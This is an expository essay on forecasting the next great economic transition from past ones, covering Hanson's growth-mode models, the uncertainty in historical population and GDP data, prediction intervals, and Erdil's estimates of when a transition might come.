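# Forecasting the next great economic transition from a handful of past ones

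## The past transitions and what is known about them

The world economy has not grown at a constant rate. When people lived by foraging, the population took roughly two hundred thousand years to double. Once farming had spread, population and output doubled about every thousand years, and since industrialisation output has come to double every fifteen to twenty years. A transition is a large, lasting rise in the growth rate of the world economy, like those that came with farming and industry. Forecasts of another transition have only two past cases to draw on, or three on a generous count.

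The farming transition began about 10,000 BCE, when some of the perhaps 4 million people then alive started to settle and farm. These communities grew so fast that they soon made up most of the world's population, according to *Economics Of The Singularity*, a 2008 essay by the economist Robin Hanson in IEEE Spectrum. Newberry (2023), in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?*, cites archaeological evidence that birth rates rose sharply after people took up agriculture. Nearly all of the gains from better farming went into supporting more people rather than raising incomes, and most people still lived barely above subsistence until about 1800.

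In the centuries around 1750, industry raised population growth from a typical 0.1% a year to about 1%, and income per head, roughly flat for millennia, began to climb too. Newberry therefore finds two transitions in the history of world population but only one in income per head. World product, the total output of the world economy, is population multiplied by income per head, so it reflects changes in both.

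### Measuring a speed-up

The growth rate of world product is the percentage by which it rises in a year. Slow growth is easier to grasp as a doubling time, which is ln 2 / ln(1 + r) for a growth rate r, or about 70 years at 1% and 690 years at 0.1%. A growth mode is a long period in which the growth rate, and so the doubling time, stays roughly constant. The speed-up at a transition is the old doubling time divided by the new one. Papers often give it as a base-2 logarithm, so a speed-up of 7 means 2 to the power 7, or 128-fold.

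Most of this work starts from the series in J. Bradford De Long's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (1998). His preferred figures, in 1990 dollars, put world product at $0.51 billion in 5000 BCE and $58.67 billion in 1500 CE. That is a 115-fold rise, or 6.8 doublings in 6,500 years, which gives a doubling time of about 950 years. The same calculation for the other two modes, using his population and income figures for the foragers, is as follows.

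| Period | World product at start and end ($ billion) | Doublings | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 to 10,000 BCE | 0.0115 to 0.372 | 5.0 | 197,000 years | 0.0004% |
| 5000 BCE to 1500 CE | 0.51 to 58.67 | 6.8 | 950 years | 0.07% |
| 1950 to 2000 | 4,082 to 41,017 | 3.3 | 15 years | 4.7% |

Farming thus sped growth up about 207-fold (7.7 as a logarithm) and industry about 63-fold (6.0). Hanson's essay has about 250 and 60.

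These factors depend on uncertain choices about dates, data and models. The farming row starts in 5000 BCE because De Long's world product hardly grows in the five thousand years before that. If it starts instead in 10,000 BCE, when farming began, the doubling time becomes about 1,575 years and the two speed-ups are nearly equal, at 125-fold and 105-fold. The modern doubling time also varies. De Long multiplied output per head since 1800 by an extra factor of four to allow for goods that did not exist then, a choice he called somewhat arbitrary. Without that adjustment, output doubled every 17.7 years from 1950 to 2000. The researcher David Roodman notes in a plain-language article for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, that world product doubled between 2000 and 2019, which gives a doubling time of 19 years. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*,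 fitted a model to such data. In one version of it, the industrial mode has not yet fully arrived, its eventual doubling time is 6.3 years, and the speed-up is 144-fold.

Dates are just as hard to establish, because a new mode can begin thousands of years before it becomes dominant. In Hanson's fits, farming becomes dominant only around 4800 BCE, about five thousand years after the first farmers. Industry becomes dominant in 1903 in one version of his model and in 2020 in another.

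Because two speed-ups provide very little evidence, Hanson looked further back for a third. The fossil record suggests that the largest animal brains doubled in size roughly every 34 million years, or some 16 times between the Cambrian explosion, about 550 million years ago, and the first humans. The forager doubling time of about 224,000 years is about 150 times shorter, a speed-up in the same range as the other two. Hanson includes brain growth because he argues that it was the process that mattered at the time, since an economy of human-like creatures could not start growing until evolution had produced a land animal with hands and a human-sized brain. He acknowledges that brain size does not translate directly into world product, and in the later essay he calls such earlier cases very speculative. The similarity between the speed-ups is suggestive, but the third compares doubling times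 for two different quantities, and other authors use different lists of transitions altogether.

### Where the numbers come from

Nobody counted the world's people in 5000 BCE, let alone what they produced. The long series are stacks of estimates by different hands.

The population figures for the earliest dates come from the ecologist Edward Deevey, who in 1960 published estimates of 125,000 humans in 1,000,000 BCE, 1 million in 300,000 BCE and 3.34 million in 25,000 BCE. He multiplied a guessed population density by a guessed inhabited area, using 0.012 people per square kilometre over 85 million square kilometres for 300,000 BCE. For dates from 10,000 BCE onwards, most authors rely on the *Atlas of World Population History* (1978) by Colin McEvedy, a psychiatrist who wrote popular historical atlases, and Richard Jones. The economist Michael Kremer combined the Atlas figures with Deevey's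 in 1993, and De Long took his population column from Kremer.

Most of the income estimates come from the economic historian Angus Maddison, who by 1995 had estimated world output per head back to 1820 and later extended his estimates back to 1 CE. De Long needed estimates covering a million years. He found that from the early nineteenth century to the Second World War, each extra percentage point of annual population growth went with about $1,165 more income per head. Making the Malthusian assumption that populations grow faster when people live further above subsistence, he used this relation to estimate ancient incomes from ancient population growth.

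Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, doubts that De Long's method is sound, because it takes a relation from the period when the world was escaping the Malthusian trap and applies it to the ages before the escape. The method has income per person rising from $404 to $494 between 1 and 1000 CE, whereas Maddison's later estimates have it falling from $467 to $453. Roodman's own series assumes $400 a year, Maddison's figure for subsistence, for 10,000 BCE and earlier. With four million people in 10,000 BCE, that gives a world product of $1.6 billion, more than four times De Long's preferred figure for that date. An error by the same factor at every date would not change the doubling times, because they depend only on ratios.

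Newer datasets still rely on older estimates. Our World in Data's world output series, updated in July 2026, runs to 2025 but still begins in 1 CE and draws on Maddison.

### How wrong the numbers may be

Errors in population estimates are usually judged by margins from HYDE, a database of past population and land use built for climate modelling. Roodman takes from it margins of about 1% for the year 2000, 25% for 1700, 75% for 1 CE and 100% for 10,000 BCE. In the original paper, *Anthropogenic land use estimates for the Holocene*, Klein Goldewijk, Beusen and colleagues (2017) give 95% for the earliest date, although their printed range of under 10,000 to 8.9 million people fits 100% better. They based the margins partly on the spread of published estimates and partly on their own judgement, and they ask readers to treat the margins with care.

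Roodman finds that the published estimates rarely differ by more than 30%. He attributes this to authors copying, adjusting and extending one another's figures, so the estimates are not independent. De Long had made much the same point about his own sources, writing that their agreement "does not mean that the estimates are correct—just that they are the same."

In *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, the economic historian Timothy Guinnane (2021) examined how McEvedy and Jones arrived at the numbers in their Atlas. They admit to having almost no data for Germany before the late Middle Ages, but they print a figure anyway. In their estimates, England gains exactly 750,000 people between 1600 and 1650 and another 750,000 by 1700. They assign 35% of countries the same growth between the years 1 and 1000. They also preferred a lower world total for 1 CE partly because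 it better fit the exponentially rising curve that, in their view, everyone agreed on. Guinnane quotes two demographers who call this "a dangerous circularity". It is worse for forecasting than ordinary noise, because a researcher who finds that a steady growth rate fits the farming era may be recovering an assumption that McEvedy and Jones put in.

How much errors of this size matter depends on how the data are used. The standard figures imply a little over seven doublings of population between 10,000 BCE and 1700. If the true population in 10,000 BCE was half or double the usual estimate of 4 million, there was one doubling more or one fewer, which changes the average doubling time by about 15%. That change is far too small to undermine the claim that growth has been many times faster since industrialisation than before it.

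The population estimates are too uncertain to settle finer questions, such as whether growth sped up within the farming era. In Kremer's figures, the population doubles about every 1,850 years between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE, and about every 1,135 years between 1 CE and 1500, which suggests that it did. But raising the estimate for 1 CE by 50%, from 170 million to 255 million, changes the doubling times to about 1,670 and 2,035 years, so that growth slows instead. A change of that size is well within HYDE's margin of error. The start of the farming transition is just as uncertain. Klein Goldewijk and colleagues estimate that the world had 19 million people in 5000 BCE, while De Long estimates 5 million. In the higher estimate, growth had picked up long before the date at which farming takes over in Hanson's model.

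Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced Kremer's numbers for 10,000 to 400 BCE to what seems to be a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. He concludes that the rise in growth around the Industrial Revolution is well established, but that almost everything about the pace of growth before it is uncertain.

The evidence is weakest for the foraging era. Hanson discarded Deevey's figures as "forty year old speculations" and instead used estimates of about 10,000 people at 2,000,000 BCE, from genetic evidence, and half a million around 750,000 BCE, from a 1984 paper by the anthropologist Kenneth Weiss. Roodman checked both estimates. The genetic figure counts the breeding population from which living people descend, which may be far smaller than the number of humans then alive. Weiss's half million appears to be an arithmetic error, since the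 density and area in his paper multiply to 9.65 million. When Roodman wrote to him, Weiss readily supposed that the paper had an error. A population of 9.65 million in 750,000 BCE would have had to shrink by more than half to reach the 4 million of 10,000 BCE, which is incompatible with a steady doubling time for foragers. Newberry gives the typical growth of hunter-gatherers as 0%. If that were literally true, their doubling time would be infinite and the size of the speed-up from foraging to farming would be undefined.

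Of the two speed-ups in the record, the industrial one is real and was somewhere between 50-fold and 150-fold, depending on definitions. The farming one very probably happened, but estimates of its size are based on a handful of guesses. Newberry cites a genetic study that found only a fivefold rise in population growth with agriculture. That study compared farmers with foragers whose numbers were already expanding, whereas the 200-fold figure is relative to foragers' average growth over a million years.

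### Whether, when and how large

Forecasts from this record tend to combine claims about whether another transition will come, when it will come and how large it will be. Hanson's summary, for example, is that the world economy will likely see a dramatic change within the next century, to a mode with a doubling time perhaps as short as two weeks. The past supports each of these three claims differently.

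The record of past transitions provides almost no evidence about whether there will be another. It includes only transitions that occurred, and two successes cannot show that a still faster growth mode is physically or economically possible. Hanson makes his forecast conditional on such a mode being possible.

Forecasts of when the next transition will come are based on how long earlier economic eras lasted, and the record contains only two completed eras and one unfinished one. Foraging lasted about 2 million years and farming roughly ten thousand, while industry has lasted less than three hundred so far. Averaging these lengths in calendar years would be meaningless, so a forecaster has to find another unit in which the eras have similar lengths, such as the number of times world product doubled. The forecast date then depends on which unit the forecaster chooses.

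Forecasts of the next transition's size are based on how much growth sped up in past transitions. These speed-ups vary much less than the waits between transitions do in calendar years, so a forecaster may feel surer about how large a transition would be than about when or whether it will come. Even the size forecast assumes that the next transition will resemble the earlier ones. In *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky sees no very strong reason why growth modes should follow any pattern in their timing or in the growth they bring, but treats Hanson's extrapolation as a reasonable best guess if they do.

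The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called forecasting from the record of similar past cases the outside view, and forecasting from the details of the case at hand the inside view. Roodman sketches an inside view of this century in which no transition occurs. Population growth fades, poorer countries finish catching up, and world growth settles at 2.5% a year or less, so the economy takes at least 28 years to double. He contrasts this with the outside view because hardly anyone foresaw the agricultural or industrial revolution either.

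## Extrapolating from growth modes

Hanson made the most detailed forecast based on these eras. He fits a sequence of growth modes to the history of world product, then assumes the next mode will outpace the present one by about as much as earlier modes outpaced their predecessors. He revised the paper several times between 1998 and the end of 2000, changing the numbers as he did. The May 2000 version lists all the fitted values.

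### World product as a sum of exponentials

The May version uses 54 estimates of world product, expressed as the number of people whom that much output could keep at subsistence. Hanson's first model treats the world economy as several economies that have grown side by side from the start:

Y(t) = A₁ · 2^(t/D₁) + A₂ · 2^(t/D₂) + A₃ · 2^(t/D₃) + …

Each term has a starting size A and a doubling time D. The slowest-growing term makes up nearly all of output at first, but a faster-growing term must eventually overtake it, however small it was at the start. The growth rate of total output is the average of the terms' growth rates, weighted by their shares of output. It therefore stays almost constant while one term dominates and rises as the next takes over.

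Hanson chose the sizes and doubling times that minimise the squared errors in the logarithm of world product, so that a 10% miss counts the same in 5000 BCE as in 1950. He needed four terms because a three-term curve fit visibly much worse. The four-term curve has an average error of 1.8%.

| Mode (sum of exponentials, May 2000) | Doubling time | Largest term from | Speed-up (base-2 log) | Doublings of world product |
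|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BCE | – | about 16 |
| Foraging | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE | 7.2 | 8.7 |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | 8.1 | 7.5 |
| (no name) | 58 years | 1730 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 1.9 | more than 6.3 |

The last column shows how much each term multiplied world product, compared with what the earlier terms would have produced alone. For brains, it shows how many times brain size doubled.

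The fit does not use the row for brains, which Hanson built from two trends in the fossil record. The mass of the largest animal doubled about every 70 million years, and brain volume relative to body volume (raised to the power 2/3) doubled about every 50 million. Brain size therefore doubled (2/3)/70 + 1/50 = 0.0295 times per million years, or once every 34 million years. If he had used the mass of the largest animal instead, the speed-up to foraging would have been 8.2 or 8.3, about twice as large.

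The 58-year mode does not match any era that historians recognise. Hanson thinks it appears only because industry rose more gradually than a plain sum of exponentials allows, so the fit requires an extra mode between farming and industry.

### Letting the modes interact

To remove the stepping stone, Hanson replaced the plus sign with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) formula, which economists use to combine inputs that can partly replace one another. If x is the output of the old mode and y that of the new one, world product is

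C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

The power a determines how abrupt the transition is. When a = 1, the formula is the plain sum again. As a grows without limit, C approaches whichever of x and y is larger, so the economy switches instantly to the faster mode. As a falls towards zero, the transition takes longer and longer.

Differentiating the formula shows why. The growth rate of C is again an average of the two growth rates, but the weight on the new mode is now

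w = y^a / (x^a + y^a)

The ratio w/(1 − w) equals (y/x)^a. While the old mode barely grows, each doubling of the new one multiplies this ratio by 2^a. For w to rise from 10% to 90%, the ratio has to grow from 1/9 to 9, an 81-fold increase, or about 6.3 doublings. The transition therefore takes about 6.3/a doublings of the new mode.

With three modes and a separate power for each of the two transitions, the CES model has as many free parameters as the four-term sum. Its average error is 1.7%, and its total squared error is 8.5% smaller than that of the four-term sum.

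| Mode (CES, May 2000) | Doubling time | Dominant from | Speed-up (base-2 log) | Doublings of world product | Power a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BCE | – | 16 | – |
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE | 7.3 | 8.9 | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 7.9 | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 7.2 | more than 9.2 | 0.094 |

A power of 2.4 implies that the farming transition took 2.6 doublings of the farming economy, or roughly 2,400 years. Hanson reads powers above 1 as a sign that the two modes compete, which makes sense for farmers and foragers, who needed the same land and labour. A power of 0.094 implies that the industrial transition takes 67 doublings of 6.3 years each, or about 430 years, from around 1800 to the 2230s. He reads powers below 1 as a sign that the modes help each other, as when better farming freed workers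 for industry and industrial technology improved farming.

The fitted modes are hard to match with any real part of the economy. Hal Finney (2000), a programmer, commented on an earlier version in the mailing-list post *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*. He was puzzled that the industrial mode would not dominate until 2019 (2020 in the May version), since farmers were already a tiny percentage of the American population and he thought the industrial output of Western countries alone should exceed world agriculture. Hanson accepts that a literal reading fails and says much of today's non-farming economy would have to belong to the old mode.

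The formula makes a literal reading even harder. At a = 0.094, two modes of equal size together produce 2^(1/0.094), or about 1,600, times as much as either would alone. This is also why the table lists more than 9.2 doublings for industry, although the fitted mode was not yet dominant in 2000, when the data end.

Hanson describes a growth mode as starting in a sector that grows much faster than the economy around it. Nearly all such sectors slow down once the size of the whole economy limits them, but very rarely one changes the economy so thoroughly that total growth accelerates to match it. In his account, a new mode can work only once the economy has reached a certain size, density or level of technology.

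If that is right, something must have been doubling every 6 to 15 years long before the world economy did, and he proposes that it was science. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world product still took around a century to double. The number of American engineers doubled every 10 years, and the number of important discoveries every 20. He calls the match weak evidence. The range of 6 to 15 years is wide, and anyone who searches enough historical series will find one that fits.

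### The next doubling time

To forecast from these tables, Hanson has to say what stays the same from one transition to the next. He assumes that each transition's speed-up is a fresh draw from one unchanging distribution, so that past speed-ups are samples of the next. (He makes a parallel assumption about how many doublings a mode lasts, which gives him dates within roughly the next century.)

In the CES model, which he prefers, a speed-up of 7.2 doublings, or 147-fold, would cut the current doubling time of 6.3 years (about 2,300 days) to about 16 days. Using each of the three past speed-ups in turn, he gets 2.3, 2.1 and 1.3 weeks. He calls this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate". The sum of exponentials gives a much wider range of 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years, depending on which of its four speed-ups recurs.

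The other versions of the paper differ in both the forecast and how firmly they state it. Hanson (1998), announcing an early draft in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, put the next doubling time between one month and four years. In March 2000, Hanson (2000) announced a revision in *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?* with a forecast of "weeks, not years". In the abstract of the December 2000 version, Hanson says that each mode grew a hundred times faster than its predecessor and forecasts "days, not years", but adds that the record only "weakly suggests" this. He is more confident in his essay *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, which Finney (2004) reposted to a mailing list. He puts the past speed-ups there at 150-fold to 300-fold and says they allow "a remarkably precise prediction" of 7 to 16 days.

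Even a gradual transition would be quick at such speeds. If the next transition had the same power as the one to industry, it would again take 67 doublings, or about three years at 2.3 weeks each. In the essay that Finney reposted, Hanson gives the example of an economy whose annual growth rate rises from 6% in 2040 to 8% in 2042, 14% in 2043, 50% in 2044 and 500% in 2046.

The two models fit the data about equally well but lead to very different forecasts. Their average errors are 1.8% and 1.7%, a difference too small to choose between them when the early population figures may be wrong by 75% or more. The CES model has one large industrial speed-up of 7.2, while the sum has two smaller ones of 3.9 and 1.9.

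### How wide the range should be

A range from 1.3 to 2.3 weeks covers only the past values, so a new value may fall outside it. If the speed-ups are exchangeable, meaning that we know nothing in advance about how one should differ from another, the next speed-up is equally likely to rank first, second, third or fourth among the four. It therefore has only a 50% chance of falling between the smallest and largest of the past three. With two past values, the chance is one in three. In general, it is (n − 1)/(n + 1) for n past values, whatever the shape of the distribution.

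A range that should hold the next value 95% of the time therefore has to extend well beyond the past ones, and how far depends on the distribution's shape. The usual choice is the normal distribution. Suppose the logarithms of all speed-ups, past and future, are independent draws from one normal distribution with unknown mean μ and standard deviation σ. The average of n past values then has variance σ²/n around μ, and the next value has variance σ², so the difference between them has variance σ²(1 + 1/n).

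Since nobody knows σ, the forecaster has to put the sample standard deviation s in its place, where s² is the sum of squared deviations from the average divided by n − 1. With few cases s may be far off, and Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom allows for that. The prediction interval, the range meant to contain the next observation with a stated frequency, is

mean ± t · s · √(1 + 1/n)

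For a 95% interval, t is 3.18 with four past cases, 4.30 with three and 12.71 with two, compared with 1.96 if σ were known exactly. With one case, s is undefined, so the method can't produce an interval.

The three speed-ups in the CES fit, as base-2 logarithms, are 7.3, 7.9 and 7.2, with a mean of 7.47 and a standard deviation of 0.38. The 95% prediction interval for the next speed-up has a half-width of 4.30 × 0.38 × √(4/3) = 1.88, so it runs from 5.59 to 9.35, or from 48-fold to 650-fold. The next doubling time would lie between about 3.5 and 48 days.

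This result depends on treating the growth of animal brains as the same kind of case as the growth of economies. Without brain growth, only 7.9 and 7.2 remain, with a mean of 7.55 and an s of 0.49. The half-width becomes 12.71 × 0.49 × √(3/2) = 7.70, so the interval runs from −0.15 to 15.25, or from 0.9-fold to 39,000-fold. The economy would double every seven years at the low end, slightly slower than in the fitted industrial mode, and every 85 minutes at the high end.

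The sum of exponentials has four speed-ups, which are 7.2, 8.1, 3.9 and 1.9 in base-2 logarithms. The extra case helps, but the values are far apart, with a standard deviation of 2.88. The interval runs from −4.99 to 15.54, or from a 32-fold slowdown to a 48,000-fold speed-up. With a starting doubling time of 15 years, the next doubling time could be anywhere from three hours to nearly 480 years.

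| Speed-ups used (base-2 logs) | Mean | s | 80% interval | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CES fit with brains: 7.3, 7.9, 7.2 | 7.47 | 0.38 | 100-fold to 310-fold | 48-fold to 650-fold |
| CES fit, economic only: 7.9, 7.2 | 7.55 | 0.49 | 51-fold to 680-fold | 0.9-fold to 39,000-fold |
| Sum of exponentials: 7.2, 8.1, 3.9, 1.9 | 5.28 | 2.88 | no change to 1,500-fold | 32-fold slowdown to 48,000-fold |

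The 80% intervals are much narrower than the 95% intervals, and the 80% interval from the two economic cases is nearly the same as the 95% interval from three cases. The 95% intervals are so wide mostly because the sample standard deviation, s, may badly understate the true one, σ.

These intervals rest on doubtful assumptions that three or four numbers cannot test. A normal distribution always gives some probability to a slowdown, but no transition can be one. The list of transitions is also selective. If growth only tripled at some point in the foraging era, the data would be too sparse to show it, and the event would not be on the list. The listed speed-ups may therefore be larger and more alike than the full set of accelerations.

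### Why two close values look precise

Speed-ups of 7.9 and 7.2 doublings differ by less than a factor of two, although the events were thousands of years apart. This is only weak evidence that speed-ups vary little, because two draws often fall close together by chance. If the true standard deviation were 1, so that speed-ups typically varied by a factor of two around their centre, two draws would land within 0.7 of each other 38% of the time. The chance would be 20% with a standard deviation of 2 (a factor of four) and 13% with a standard deviation of 3 (a factor of eight). Three values as close together as 7.3, 7.9 and 7.2 are better evidence, since they would occur 13% of the time with a standard deviation of 1 and under 4% of the time with a standard deviation of 2.

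For two cases, the 95% formula simplifies to their mean plus or minus eleven times the gap between them, so any change in the gap changes the forecast's margin on either side by eleven times as much.

The March 2000 version of Hanson's paper, whose tables Finney quoted in his post, shows that the formula can go badly wrong. The CES model there gave farming and industry the same speed-up of 7.2, so the formula predicts a 147-fold speed-up with a 95% interval of zero width. The same table has a third speed-up of 3.4, between two early human modes. Adding it widens the interval to run from a 31-fold slowdown to a 117,000-fold speed-up.

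Soon afterwards, in another message headed *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, Hanson (2000) announced a revision based on newer estimates of prehistoric population. In the May tables, the doubling time for foragers rises from 130,000 to 224,000 years. Although nothing about farming or industry had changed, that revision alone raised the farming speed-up from 7.2 to 7.9 and widened the interval for the two economic cases from a single point to a range of 0.9-fold to 39,000-fold.

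The formula is correct, because the 95% refers to how often the procedure succeeds. Over many imaginary histories, each with its own two draws, 95% of the intervals would contain the next value. Very wide intervals almost always contain it, while very narrow ones, which come from pairs that happen to be close, miss it much more often. A forecaster with a very narrow interval cannot claim 95% confidence in it without outside knowledge of how much speed-ups vary, which a Bayesian prior supplies.

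### Errors in the fitted modes

The t interval treats each speed-up as an exact measurement, although each is a ratio of two fitted doubling times. Neighbouring speed-ups share a doubling time, so their errors are not independent. Independent errors would tend to spread the values out, and s would already reflect them. But if the fitted doubling time for foragers is too short, the speed-up from brains to foraging will be too large and the speed-up from foraging to farming too small by the same factor. This can bring the two values closer together as easily as it can move them apart, and when it brings them closer, the interval is too narrow.

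The foragers' doubling time could easily be wrong, since the genetic figure of 10,000 people two million years ago may be far too low. If 200,000 humans were alive then, the doubling time was about twice as long, and the three speed-ups become 6.3, 8.9 and 7.2 doublings. Their mean is still 7.47, but the 95% interval widens from 48–650-fold to 1.9–17,000-fold.

The mean does not change because the middle doubling times cancel when one adds the logarithms of the speed-ups. The average speed-up depends only on the first and last doubling times and the number of transitions between them, while the width of the interval depends on all the uncertain doubling times in the middle.

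De Long's series, used without a model, gives a more extreme example. The central forecast is about 114-fold whether farming growth is measured from 5000 BCE or from 10,000 BCE. Starting from 5000 BCE, the past speed-ups are 207-fold and 63-fold, and the 95% interval runs from a 4,000-fold slowdown to a 55-million-fold speed-up. Starting from 10,000 BCE, they are 125-fold and 105-fold, and the interval runs from 17-fold to 780-fold. The forecast's apparent precision therefore depends on the starting date, and no date is obviously right.

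The end of the series is uncertain too. No economist has observed a 6.3-year doubling time for the world economy, and Finney doubted that industry could sustain it. A refit to data ending in 1900 gives nearly the same figure, 6.4 years, which suggests that the estimate does not depend on a few recent points. But the fitted curve implies average growth of about 5.4% a year between 2000 and 2019, while actual growth was 3.7%. De Long's allowance for new kinds of goods would add only about 0.7 percentage points.

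If we take the observed 19-year doubling time as the industrial mode's, its speed-up over farming falls to 5.6 doublings. Together with the speed-ups of 7.3 and 7.9, that gives a 95% interval from about 2-fold to about 7,500-fold. A forecaster unsure which fit is right has to allow for all of these intervals, and the range from 48-fold to 650-fold is close to the narrowest.

### Whether the model can be wrong

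Roodman's main objection, in a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, is that Hanson never says how to measure a good fit. Nearly everyone else who has modelled very long-run growth leaves this out too. Suppose someone proposes that population equals a curve f(t) plus an error e, and says nothing more about e. "The problem with stopping there is that every model then fits", Roodman writes, because e can absorb any discrepancy, even if the curve is the Manhattan skyline.

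A model is testable only if it includes a description of its errors. The standard assumption is that the errors are independent draws from the same distribution, centred on zero. A wrong curve will usually violate this by being too low for a long stretch and then too high for another.

Hanson reports that the main errors in his four-term fit seem to come from fluctuations that last 500 to 1,500 years, which the model leaves out. If so, neighbouring data points largely repeat one another, and the 54 points contain far less information than 54 independent ones would. Eight free parameters are a lot to estimate from so little information. Without a model of the errors, the doubling times also have no standard errors, so nobody can tell whether 7.2 and 7.9 differ by more than noise.

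Garfinkel, whose paper prompted the discussion, calls three eras of exponential growth the neatest alternative to continuous acceleration, but he doubts that growth was so regular. He thinks it more likely that growth within each era was irregular and hard to characterise, with a rough upper limit on its rate. In that case, an era's doubling time is only an average, and it depends on the dates chosen for the era's start and end.

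Roodman also finds little theory behind the model, remarking that, taken literally, it implies the seeds of every economic revolution were already present two million years ago and only needed time to become measurable. In the model, world product depends on the date alone, so a plague that halved the economy in 1300 would not change the timing of industry. That is hard to reconcile with Hanson's own suggestion that a new mode cannot start until the economy is large enough.

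Roodman also criticizes where the extrapolation stops. He observes that applying the same reasoning repeatedly leads to a cascade of revolutions that ends in infinite output at a finite date. If the next mode doubled every 2.3 weeks and lasted nine doublings, it would give way after about five months to one that doubled in less than three hours. Hanson instead expects growth to hit fundamental physical limits within a few decades of the next transition at most, and he leaves open how many faster modes could occur before then. But limits that can stop the second step of a cascade might also shrink the first, and past speed-ups provide no evidence about those limits.

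Hanson defends his method by arguing that every forecast assumes something carries over from the past. People who expect steady growth to continue are also extrapolating, from a century or so in which the growth rate hardly changed. In the essay that Finney reposted, he grants that this is a natural reading of the last hundred years, but points out that over longer spans growth rates have occasionally jumped by enormous factors relatively quickly. If another jump comes, the sizes of the earlier ones are the only direct evidence of how large it will be, however weak the regularity among them. Hanson answers the objection that a two-week doubling time is absurd by arguing that similar predictions would have seemed just as fantastic before the previous transitions.

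This is a good reason not to dismiss a hundredfold speed-up outright. A forager told of an economy that doubled every 900 years, or a medieval farmer told of one that doubled every 15 years, would have experienced nothing like it. But the argument applies equally to a fivefold speed-up and a five-thousandfold one, so it cannot justify a forecast as narrow as 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

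## Estimating when the next transition will come

Even an exact forecast of how much growth will speed up wouldn't tell us when. One way to estimate the date is to treat each growth mode as a wait that ends in a transition, and ask how much longer the present wait is likely to last. In *Phase transitions and AGI*, an essay on artificial general intelligence (AGI), the forecaster Ege Erdil first makes this estimate from the past modes alone, then adjusts it for evidence about AI.

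### A constant but unknown rate

Erdil measures the length of a mode by how many times world product doubled during it. Hanson's fits give 8.9 doublings for foraging and 7.5 for farming, and Erdil estimates about 10 for industry so far.

Suppose a transition is equally likely to arrive in every doubling, however long the mode has already lasted. The lengths of modes then follow an exponential distribution. If the rate is λ per doubling, a mode lasts more than x doublings with probability e^(−λx), and the average length is 1/λ doublings.

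Nobody knows λ, so Erdil gives it a prior, a probability distribution over its possible values before considering the data. Erdil uses the Jeffreys prior, a standard choice for an unknown rate, which is proportional to 1/λ. It makes a rate between 0.1% and 1% as likely as one between 1% and 10%, and it has the same form whether one counts in doublings or tenfold increases.

A completed mode of length L has probability density λe^(−λL). For the mode still under way, all we know is that it has lasted at least 10 doublings, which has probability e^(−10λ). Multiplying everything together gives the posterior, up to a constant:

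(1/λ) · λe^(−8.9λ) · λe^(−7.5λ) · e^(−10λ) = λe^(−26.4λ)

The 26.4 is the total number of doublings on record. Averaging e^(−λx) over this posterior gives the chance that the industrial mode lasts at least x more doublings:

P(at least x more) = (26.4 / (26.4 + x))²

The exponent is 2 because two modes have ended in a transition. The formula gives a 0.864 probability of no transition within two doublings (x = 2), so the chance of one is about 14%. The chance within five doublings is 29%, and the median wait is 26.4 × (√2 − 1), or about 11 doublings. Erdil found the distribution by simulation and also gets 14% for two doublings.

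If world product keeps doubling every 19 years, the median wait for the next transition is about 210 years, and the chance of one within a century is 30%. If growth slows to 2.5% a year, as in Roodman's inside view, world product doubles only 3.6 times in a century and the chance falls to 22%.

Changing the inputs has only a modest effect on the estimate. If industry has had 12 doublings instead of 10, the chance of a transition within the next two doublings is 13%. If 200,000 humans were alive two million years ago instead of 10,000, foraging lasted only 4.6 doublings, and that chance is 16%.

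### Why Erdil also quotes a median of seven

Later in the essay, Erdil uses a cruder calculation to get a median wait of around 7 doublings. A mode that has lasted about 10 doublings suggests a transition rate of roughly 10% per doubling, and if the rate is exactly 10%, the median is ln 2 / 0.1 ≈ 6.9.

The two medians differ partly because the full record suggests a lower rate, 2 transitions in 26.4 doublings, or 7.6% per doubling. That rate alone would give a median of 9.1 doublings. The rest of the difference comes from uncertainty about the rate. It may well be 2% or 3%, which would make the wait very long, and averaging over such possibilities raises the median to 11 doublings.

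The total should include the ten doublings that have already passed. They are easy to leave out because an exponential wait has no memory, but doing so lowers the total from 26.4 to 16.4. This gives a mistaken median of 6.8 doublings, or about 7, and a 21% chance of a transition within two doublings.

*The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) explains what is wrong with this. If the rate at which a thing is likely to end is known and constant, its age does not help predict how much longer it will last. If the rate is constant but unknown, survival is evidence that the rate is low, so the expected remaining life grows with age even though the thing itself has not become sturdier. Laplace's rule of succession, for repeated trials with an unknown chance of success, works the same way.

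In Erdil's model, the estimated transition rate is 2/16.4, or 12% per doubling, at the start of the industrial mode. After ten doublings without a transition, it falls to 2/26.4, or 7.6%.

Erdil argues that the absence of visible acceleration today should not change the forecast for the next century. In the two past transitions, the first signs appeared less than half of the old mode's doubling time beforehand. With a doubling time of about 20 years, the first signs of the next transition would appear less than a decade before it.

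### The range of rates that fit the record

A frequentist can estimate the transition rate λ without a prior, using only the two transitions observed in 26.4 doublings. The quantity 2 × 26.4 × λ approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with four degrees of freedom, which has 95% of its probability between 0.484 and 11.14. Dividing by 52.8 gives a 95% confidence interval for λ of 0.009 to 0.21 per doubling. The interval is approximate because the chi-squared distribution is exact only when observation stops at a transition, and this record stops today.

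At the low end of that interval, modes last 109 doublings on average, and the chance of a transition within the next two doublings is under 2%. At the high end, they last 4.7 doublings, and the chance is 34%. The median wait is about 1,400 years at the low end and about 60 at the high end.

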